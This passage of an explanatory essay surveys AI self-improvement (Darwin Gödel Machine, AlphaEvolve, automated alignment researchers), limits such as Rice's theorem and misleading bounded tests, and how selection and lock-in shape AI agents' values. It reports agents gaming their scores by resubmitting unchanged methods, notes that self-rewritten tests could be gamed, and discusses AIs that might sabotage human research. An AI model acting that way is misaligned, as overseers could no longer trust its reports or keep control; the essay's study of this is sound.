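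3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
4. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves a tool for viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. These changes helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the original agent solved 19 per cent of 200 tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

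The researchers also tried having the original agent do all the rewriting. Gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents had become better at making improvements. In another version, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have eliminated them, but the archive kept them, giving them slack as the empty land did for Alexander's animals.

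The agents could read their own Python code and logs, but most of their reasoning happened inside the model, and nobody had to know how it works. The weights, the tests and the rules of the archive stayed fixed. Other systems have fewer restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages, judging an agent by its descendants.

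### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves many kinds of programs. The user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. Gemini models receive earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system runs and scores each new version, then stores the promising ones to include in later prompts.

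Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system improved a program used to train Gemini, the model it runs on. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made one routine 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. Neither change required any knowledge of how Gemini thinks, because the computers do the same work as before, just more efficiently.

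In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit designed by AlphaEvolve as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can use a circuit they would never have thought of, as long as they can check that it gives the right outputs. Google adopted an earlier AlphaEvolve circuit only after it passed such a check.

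AlphaEvolve can work only on problems that a machine can grade, and people have to write the grading function, which can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They had to understand very precisely what they wanted, even though they did not need to understand the programs it would produce.

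### Automated alignment research

Honesty is harder to measure than speed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion weights). The behaviours included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

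Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each copy wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received its scores on three to five tests, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. A monitor rejected programs that used test data or imitated a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

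The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. This comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

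In the earlier project *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic, nine agents working a combined 800 hours closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

The experiment closest to self-redesign used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

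Each method for the small models came with a short paper on how the training worked, but the agents did not have to explain what the training would change inside the network. The methods against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) are a partial exception, because some altered the activation pattern behind refusals, which interpretability researchers had already found.

| System | What it changed | What judged the changes | What stayed fixed |
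|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' own Python code | Programming tasks | The model's weights, the tests and the archive rules |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | A function the user wrote | The rest of the program and the scoring function |
| Agents of Chen and colleagues | Another model's weights, through training | Three to five safety tests and a check on general ability | The agents' own weights, the tests and the training budget |

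### Rice's theorem

Ideally, a self-improving agent would accept every change that improves it and reject all others. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no program can do this for every possible change.

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. A program can easily check whether another program has more than 100 lines. But if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no program can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

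Suppose a checker could tell whether any program prints 1 when given the input 0. To find out whether some program P ever stops, you could write a new program that runs P and then prints 1. The new program prints 1 if P stops and nothing if P runs forever. You could therefore use the checker to find out whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that no agent can fully certify its own general intelligence, and concludes that self-improvement schemes relying on such a certificate are "ill-posed". But the argument rules out only a method that judges every agent correctly. A self-improving agent needs to judge its next version, which may be much easier.

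### The candidate that is good if rejected

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a change that defeats any supposedly perfect gate. A program counts as good if it prints 1 on the input 0, and as bad otherwise. The current agent is bad. The gate can use any method that always reaches a decision.

The candidate to replace the current agent contains the gate's code and, by Kleene's recursion theorem, can use its own text. It works like this:

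1. It runs the gate on itself to find out whether the gate accepts it.
2. If the gate accepts it, it prints 0. It is then no better than the current agent, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
3. If the gate rejects it, it prints 1. It is then better than the current agent, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Lloyd's contrary decider used the same trick against predictions. The trick works for any measure of quality that depends only on what programs do, as long as some program is better than another.

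No searcher can always find an improvement in a list that contains one, even though this requires less than judging every candidate and the searcher can read the program that generates the list. Suppose the first candidate runs the searcher, prints 0 if the searcher picks it, and prints 1 otherwise, while all the other candidates are copies of the current agent. If the searcher picks the first candidate, it has picked a bad one. If it does anything else, the first candidate is the only improvement on the list and the searcher has missed it.

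Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong about any candidate at most a third of the time. A program without randomness could run this gate on every possible sequence of coin flips and accept the candidate if most of them led to acceptance. That program would always be right, but no such program can exist. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not just a program.

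### How bounded tests can mislead

The guarantees hold again if the gate measures something more limited, such as whether a program prints 1 within a million steps. If there are finitely many candidates and a time limit for generating each one, the gate can run each candidate for a million steps and return the first that scores higher than the current agent. The candidate that contains the gate no longer causes trouble, because it has to run the gate before printing anything. That takes more than a million steps, so it scores 0.

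But the bounded score may differ from true quality. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of updates in which every step raises the score and lowers the quality. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and a time limit for each. At first it can solve all ten, but too slowly to get credit for any of them. Each update makes it fast enough at one more task but leaves it unable to solve another.

| Version | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too late | Failed | Solved in total (true score) |
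|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because each one passes its test, and nothing in the chain tries to deceive it. A test with a longer time limit would expose the loss in quality, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They don't say how fast quality could fall if the source of the proposed updates adapted to that schedule.

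Tests are also noisy. If 1,000 useless changes each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 50 will pass. Some of the automated alignment researchers tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, though no cheating attempt became a reported result.

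Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, argues that a higher test score is not enough to show that a successor will do better in use. Lu proposes testing the successor on fresh tasks, limiting the chance of error across the whole series of updates, and allowing for differences between the tests and the real work.

### How much a cautious gate can achieve

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The result rules out only a gate that never accepts a bad change and also never misses a good one. Either is easy alone, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A more useful cautious gate accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's machine does. If its axioms are true, it never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Such a gate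 also faces the Löbian obstacle if it has to approve a successor that relies on proofs of its own.

Missed improvements slow an agent down but do it no damage. If a gate misses nine out of ten, the agent can compensate by proposing ten times as many changes, unless the gate keeps missing the same kind. For example, a gate with a limit of a million steps will never accept an improvement that takes longer to appear, however many changes the agent proposes.

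The chain of misleading updates is more worrying than the candidate that is good if rejected, because the chain requires only that the test leave something out, and practical tests generally do. The candidate has to run the gate or predict its decision, which most changes don't do, although an agent that saw enough of the gate's decisions could learn to predict them. But Moser and colleagues built their chain by hand, so it proves that quality can decline in this way, not how often it would.

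### The ceiling when the weights stay fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only the software around its model, known as the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) examines how far this kind of improvement can go. If quality has a maximum, total future gains cannot exceed the gap between current quality and that maximum. An agent at 0.4 with a maximum of 0.9 can gain only 0.5 in total, so the gain per round must eventually shrink towards zero.

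Their theorem about fixed weights assumes that a better scaffold can bring new improvements within reach while the weights stay the same, and that each set of weights has a limit that no scaffold can raise. Under these assumptions, an agent with fixed weights must eventually level off, though it could improve quickly before then.

This conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which nobody has proved. Even if it is true, the ceiling could be very high, since the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores with its weights unchanged. An agent that can write programs might also write one that trains a new model, to which the old ceiling would not apply. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents doing this, but left it out of their experiment because of the cost.

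Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also gave models four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. Claude Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029 over the three rounds of revision. But work on a problem stopped once it was solved, so each round had fewer and harder problems left. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one commit to the next. The same thing happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the decline may have nothing to do with fixed weights. The researchers have proposed but not run a better experiment, which would keep the model fixed, improve its tools step by step, and test whether it solves problems that it previously could not solve in many tries.

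Adding more agents does not necessarily help. If a system picks the best answer from several agents, it can do no better than the agent with the highest ceiling. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different problems, but in a comparison of 30 agents from one model family, most failed on the same 23 of the 55 problems.

Lu gives a small example where one can prove what a fixed part rules out. A program has four inputs, each on or off. One switch combines the first two, another combines the last two, and a final switch combines the results. Each switch can be AND (on if both are on), OR (on if at least one is on) or XOR (on if exactly one is on). The program should output "on" if the first two inputs are both on or the last two are both on.

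Suppose an agent can change the first two switches, but the final one must remain AND. When the first two inputs are on and the last two are off, the answer should be "on". But AND, OR and XOR all turn two offs into an off, so the final AND receives an off and gives "off". No search will find the right program until the agent can change the final switch. In a version with eight inputs and every switch free to change, two agents could reach the same 2,187 programs. The one that learned from failed tests needed about 10 tests on average to find a correct one, compared with 1,094 for the one that did not.

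### Which changes need an explanation

An agent can safely change itself without understanding why the change works if the effects appear quickly, its tests measure everything that matters, and the agent can restore the old version. A faster routine, a better editing tool, and a new value for the bishop in a chess program can all meet these conditions. An agent could even replace its whole scaffold this way if it kept a copy of the old one.

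Changes that work only in combination are harder to find. If no change helps until all the others are in place, the agent has to test whole combinations, like the burglar at Simon's safe when the dials do not click at the correct settings. With an explanation of how its parts depend on one another, the agent could identify which changes to make together.

Gradient descent changes billions of weights at once, but in small steps that each reduce the error, so it cannot move toward a distant design if the designs along the way are much worse. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's can carry a system through a short dip in quality, but probably not through millions of useless intermediate versions. Yudkowsky's example of reassigning a codon would require a leap past such versions.

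An apparent counterexample is AlphaEvolve, which changed the starting values, the measure of error and the procedure for reducing that error in one of its searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969. But Novikov and colleagues report that changes of this kind took 15 mutations, so AlphaEvolve could test them along the way. Its proposals also came from models that had learned a great deal about how such programs work, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the weights of a large network.

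Testing is also a poor guide when harm appears late. The automated alignment researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an agent has worked for days. An agent that had to wait ten days for each test result before choosing its next change could make only 36 changes a year. The researchers also did not check whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

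Some harms have no test, because nobody has thought of them or because people cannot easily judge the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a new system was safe.

An explanation can reveal some of these problems earlier. An agent that knew which circuits represented its goal could check whether a change had altered them, without waiting years for a bad decision. It could do this without understanding the rest of itself, but it would have to be sure it had found all the relevant circuits.

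The same difficulty arises when an agent changes the standard it uses to judge changes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that a system able to rewrite its own tests could learn to game them instead of improving. If an agent changed its own goal, the new version might approve of the change by its new standards. The Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and the automated alignment researchers avoided this problem because people chose the tests and kept them fixed. An agent that wanted better tests would need some account of what the old ones had missed, which it could not get from its score on them.

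## How much slack partial self-understanding leaves

If agents can never fully understand themselves, they might keep values that do not help them win, simply because they cannot find those values or do not know what they cost. An AI that became fond of music during training, for example, might never discover that the fondness slows it down. Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. No agent fully understands itself.
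2. So an agent cannot tell which of its traits put it at a disadvantage.
3. So it does not remove them.
4. Nothing else removes them either.
5. Therefore values that do not help agents win survive, however capable the agents become.

No agent fully understands itself, but an agent may still be able to find the traits that make it less effective. The permanent limits apply to exact self-prediction, to proofs that one's whole system of reasoning is sound, and to complete records of one's present state. An agent could lack all of these and still notice that it gets less done when it listens to music. Only a limit on predicting the effects of changing itself would keep such drawbacks hidden, and an agent can get around many limits of that kind by running tests.

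### Measuring what a trait costs

An agent can measure how much a trait hurts its performance even if it cannot explain the trait, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes. The agent runs one version of itself with the trait and one without, and compares their scores. But scores vary from trial to trial because some tasks are harder than others, and this variation can hide a small difference.

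The agent needs about 16σ²/δ² trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary. If σ is 10 per cent, detecting a trait that lowers scores by 1 per cent takes about 1,600 trials of each version, and detecting one that lowers them by 0.1 per cent takes about 160,000.

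Many small handicaps can therefore add up to a large one that is hard to detect. A hundred traits that each handicap the agent by 0.1 per cent would together handicap it by nearly 10 per cent, but testing them one at a time would take 32 million trials. The agent could remove ten at once to make the effect easier to see, though one useful trait in the group could mask the harm from the other nine. And if minds are as tangled as Hanson expects, removing a trait might break something else, so the test would measure that damage along with the gain.

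These obstacles shrink as agents become more capable. If an agent had 300,000 copies, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, each copy would need to run only about 107 of the 32 million trials. Giving both versions the same tasks would also reduce the noise. If σ fell from 10 to 2 per cent, the agent could detect a loss of 0.1 per cent with 6,400 trials of each version instead of 160,000. Not knowing how much a trait harms it therefore keeps an agent from deliberately removing the trait only while measuring the harm is more trouble than the trait.

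### Selection without understanding

Competition can eliminate a trait that no agent has noticed. Suppose half of a large population has a trait that makes their numbers grow 0.1 per cent less in each period than everyone else's. After 1,000 periods, those with the trait make up 27 per cent of the population, and after 5,000, less than 1 per cent.

| Cost of the trait per period | Trials of each version needed to detect it | Bearers' share after 1,000 periods, starting from half |
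|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 160,000 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 16 million | 47.5% |

Selection among agents can occur even when ignorance prevents them from deliberately optimizing themselves. It requires only that agents differ, that the differences affect how fast they grow, and that their copies or successors inherit those differences.

If every agent descends from one trained network that was fond of music, the fondness puts them all at the same disadvantage, and selection against it can start only when an agent without it appears. Such an agent could appear without anyone understanding the fondness, since a new training run or a random change could remove it by accident. The fondness would last longer if every way of losing it also damaged something useful, because the agents without it would then do worse.

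### The drift barrier

Selection can also fail to remove small disadvantages, because luck affects which agents do well. Biologists have studied this problem in mutation rates. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection should favor lower mutation rates. Michael Lynch's drift barrier hypothesis proposes why the rate might stop falling before it reaches the physical minimum. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) explains that a gene variant that causes a few extra mutations per generation harms its carriers only slightly. In a small population, chance differences in who leaves offspring, called genetic drift, can outweigh this disadvantage, so the variant may spread anyway.

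*Splendor and misery of adaptation* gives a rule for when drift outweighs selection. The rule multiplies s, the size of a mutation's advantage or disadvantage, by Ne, the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift). If Ne × s is much greater than 1, selection determines what happens to the mutation. If it is less than 1, the mutation is "invisible" to selection. A disadvantage of 0.1 per cent is therefore invisible in an effective population of fewer than about 1,000.

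In a standard model of drift, each new generation copies randomly chosen members of the last one, with a slight preference for the more successful. Suppose again that half the agents have a trait that lowers their success by 0.1 per cent. Among 100 agents, the trait has a 48 per cent chance of eventually spreading to all of them, close to the 50 per cent chance for a trait with no effect on success. Among 2,000 agents the chance is 12 per cent, and among 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000.

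Genetic drift also keeps populations away from the best version of a trait. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) models species under the same selection towards one ideal value. The species' average trait values still scatter around that ideal, with a variance inversely proportional to effective population size. A species with four times the effective population size will typically be half as far from the ideal.

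The evidence for the drift barrier is strongest in comparisons between very different forms of life. *Wanted*, a paper on how evolution regulates random variation in organisms, reports that the hypothesis fits mutation rates across cellular life well, with a squared correlation of about 0.8. The evidence is less clear among animals. De Manuel and colleagues find that animals' mutation rates per generation differ only about tenfold, and they doubt that drift explains the differences among mammals. Mutation rates are also influenced by the time and energy that cells use to proofread and repair DNA, which *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* calls the cost of fidelity.

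For AI agents, the rule implies that slack depends on the number of independent competitors. A million copies of one program that all receive the same updates count as one competitor. If ten such systems dominated the world, a trait that lowered fitness by 1 per cent could survive by luck, whether or not its bearers understood themselves. Among a billion independent agents, selection could act on reductions as small as a few parts in a billion.

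Slack also depends on how long the same traits remain harmful. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to spread the practices that suit any one level of technology. If the trait with the 0.1 per cent disadvantage became harmless after 100 periods, the share of agents with it would have fallen only from 50 to 47.5 per cent. Agents might therefore have more slack during rapid self-improvement than after it ends.

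### Keeping a value while copying the winners

Suppose an agent learned exactly how much each of its traits slowed it down. It would drop a pointless habit, such as checking every sum five times when twice is enough. But it would have a reason to keep its fondness for music, because it wants the music. As Omohundro argued, an agent judges changes to itself by its present goals, so learning that a value slows it down does not automatically make it want to lose that value. With full self-understanding, the agent could remove the value, or keep it and remove everything else that slowed it down.

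The agent could also postpone its spending on music. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and invest them equally well, but one spends 5 per cent of what it has on music every year. After 30 years the other has nearly five times as much. If the music lover waits, it stays level with its rival and can have far more music later. More generally, an agent might copy whatever methods are winning and differ from its rivals only in what it eventually uses the proceeds for. The claim that agents with any values can do this is called the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If it is true, competition determines how agents behave but not what they ultimately value.

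An agent needs some self-understanding to do this. If it cannot locate or control its fondness for music, it cannot save the music for later.

Even an agent that understands itself perfectly may be unable to copy the winners' methods. It may refuse to lie when lying would give it an advantage, or the winning method may cause suffering that it wants to prevent. It may also have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans, when its rivals do not.

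The hardest rivals to match would be like locusts, wanting only to grow and consume. A locust would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. The music lover wants the galaxy for concerts, so if it copied the locust, it would destroy the resources it was competing for. The two would also find it hard to reach an agreement. In an ordinary arms race, both sides can gain from a treaty because they would prefer to have fewer weapons and more of something else, but the locust has no other use for the resources a treaty would save.

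A world of locusts might still contain some things that people value. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit each other, and cooperation or curiosity might help them grow. Those traits would survive without slack because they were useful.

Putting off the music also works only if the competition eventually eases. Otherwise, the agent may keep its love of music forever without ever hearing any.

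### Whether self-improvers converge on one design

Yampolskiy proposes that all systems that improve themselves towards superintelligence will end up with the same design. If intelligence has an upper limit, they would reach it by different routes and then all shrink to the same smallest program. He expects their goals to converge too, since almost any agent has reasons to gather resources and protect itself. If both happened, there would be no slack left.

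Yampolskiy names several conditions under which self-improving systems would not converge on the same design. Intelligence may have no limit, several equally short programs may reach the maximum, or the systems may specialise in different environments. The smallest program may also be impossible to find, because no algorithm can find the shortest equivalent of every program. Systems might then settle for designs that contain unnecessary code.

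The convergence of goals is more doubtful still. A miser and a philanthropist both want money, but for different purposes. Describing an agent's final purpose may also take up very little of its program. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits out of a billion and slows the agent down in proportion, by one part in a million. Even in a vast population, selection would take almost 700,000 periods to halve the number of agents with this purpose relative to those without it. In an effective population below a million, selection would have almost no effect. Most of the disadvantage of having a value comes from the resources an agent devotes to it, and the agent can postpone using them.

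Yampolskiy also infers that convergence would put a single decision-maker in control of everything. If so, convergence would end the competition that was supposed to remove disadvantageous values, and the decision-maker could keep any it still had.

### The price of staying the same

If an agent puts off music until later, it and its copies and successors must still want music when the time comes. Making sure that they do takes time and resources. Agents that care less about what their successors value can skip the checks, try riskier designs and copy themselves more freely, which gives them an advantage even if they are no more skilled.

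Suppose a careful lineage of agents grows by 2 per cent with each redesign and never loses its goal. A reckless lineage starts with the same resources and the same goal, but grows by 4 per cent with each redesign and runs a 2 per cent risk each time of losing the goal. After 100 redesigns, the careful lineage has 7.2 times its original resources. The reckless one has 50.5 times, but only a 13 per cent chance of still having the goal, so on average it devotes 6.7 times its original resources to that goal. The careful lineage therefore serves the goal slightly better on average, but it holds only an eighth of the two lineages' combined resources.

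Selection would probably favour an intermediate degree of stability, which would vary with the circumstances. It would not favour complete recklessness, because a lineage that changed entirely at each redesign would not pass on its recklessness either. This is loosely similar to biology, where, according to *Wanted*, all random variation is harmful in a population already at its optimum, but some of it helps a population that is not.

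Partial self-understanding makes it harder for an agent to keep its values stable, because an agent that cannot read its successor's goals has to test the successor at length or risk that its goals are different. Not understanding itself can keep an agent from finding and removing a value that makes it less competitive, but it also makes that value harder to pass on. Under strong competition, the second effect probably matters more, because selection can remove the value even if the agent never discovers it.

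### Agents that refuse to improve

Ignorance might still create slack indirectly, by making agents reluctant to change. Salib argues that an AI unable to align a successor with its own goals would prefer not to build one. If every agent held back for this reason, they would compete less to improve, and their present values would last longer.

An AI could not align a successor just by training it on the rewards that had shaped its own goals. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required one key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had learned to value the keys themselves. A successor trained on the same rewards might learn to value something different.

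The main objection is that less careful rivals would go ahead. If each agent independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent for three agents but only 12 per cent for twenty. Agents could also compete without redesigning their minds, for instance by building faster chips, which Salib considers a relatively safe kind of improvement.

Salib thinks AIs may coordinate better than people do, and also that there may be very few of them at first. They could show each other their code, and exact copies could infer each other's plans from their own. They might sabotage human research to stop people from building something stronger. But he acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. Assadi doubts that it could, since the "code" of a scaled-up version of today's systems may be no more transparent to AIs than our brains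 are to us. These agents would then have trouble convincing one another that they were holding back, because of the same ignorance that gave them a reason to do so.

### Preserving values without reading them

Agents may be able to preserve a value without understanding how it works. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that human-level AI would make it feasible to maintain detailed values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. A computer can copy a digital mind exactly without interpreting its values, just as von Neumann's machine copied its tape without interpreting it.

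Digital error correction can make the copies very reliable. In the simplest method, a computer stores each bit several times and uses the majority value. If each stored bit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Keeping copies in many places protects the data against earthquakes and other local disasters.

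Error correction does not prevent learning from changing an agent's values. An agent has to keep learning to remain competent. If its values are spread through the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experience could change them even if the computer processes every bit correctly. A goal also depends on concepts, whose meaning may shift as the agent learns.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several precautions that do not require anyone to read the AIs' values. An institution could reset its AIs to an earlier state after each task, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. When a new dilemma arose, it could start up a copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. It could also explain the situation to several copies in different ways and let them debate or vote. A vote would cancel out random drift, but not a change that the explanations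 caused in every copy. At the extreme, the institution could ban philosophy or halt technological progress to avoid questions that might unsettle its values.

This is a good argument that values can outlast an agent's ignorance of them, but it assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. The values would survive because the institution had already won and could stop anyone from building less careful AIs, which would give it time for all these resets and tests. In a close contest, an agent that kept discarding what it had learned would fall behind rivals that did not.

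### What could end the competition

In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is a past example of this. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for it, even though early farmers were sicker and more malnourished. Farming could spread this way even if nobody preferred it or understood what it would do to them.

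Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** It could ban practices that win but that almost nobody wants.
- **Strong coordination between many parties.** In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and drew lots for fishing spots. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.
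- **A strong advantage for defence.** A group that nobody can conquer can afford to live inefficiently. Remote islanders such as the Andamanese remained hunter-gatherers partly because farmers could not reach them by sea.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when world government, strong coordination and defensive advantage are all absent, then it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Suppose the chance of no world government is 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination given that is 50 per cent, and the chance of no defensive advantage given both is 70 per cent. Multiplying these puts the probability of an evolutionary future at 21 per cent or more.

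Self-understanding matters most for coordination. Agents that could read each other's designs might be able to verify each other's promises, although technology could also make deception easier. A world government or an advantage of defense over attack could protect the values of agents that understood very little about themselves. But a government able to suppress every way of life that could outcompete theirs would be dangerous, since it could become a tyranny or end all experiment and growth.

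### Four cases

The amount of slack depends on both self-understanding and the strength of competition.

| | Strong competition | Weak competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Full self-understanding** | Agents remove useless habits. A costly value lasts if they can put off acting on it and cheaply pass it on to their successors. | Agents keep the values they want and remove whatever they do not want. |
| **Partial self-understanding** | Selection removes costly traits that agents have not noticed, and redesign may change their values by accident. Very small costs remain. | Costly traits can last because nobody finds them or has to remove them, though learning and redesign may still change them. |

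Under weak competition, a music lover could keep its music by choice if it understood itself, and might keep it by accident even if it did not. Under strong competition, a music lover that did not understand itself would keep its music only if the music used almost no resources. An agent that wanted to keep a resource-intensive value would therefore have good reason to seek more self-understanding, which would help it save resources elsewhere and check that its successors shared the value. Self-understanding would not be enough against locusts, because the agent could not copy their methods without giving up what it wanted.

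Competition may also be strong for a while and then stop. Suppose many agents compete for 100 periods, after which one of them gains control of everything. A value that put its holders at a 0.1 per cent disadvantage each period would have little time to become rarer, so the winner would be almost as likely to hold it as if it carried no disadvantage. The winner could then use the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* to preserve the value for millions of years without learning how the value works.
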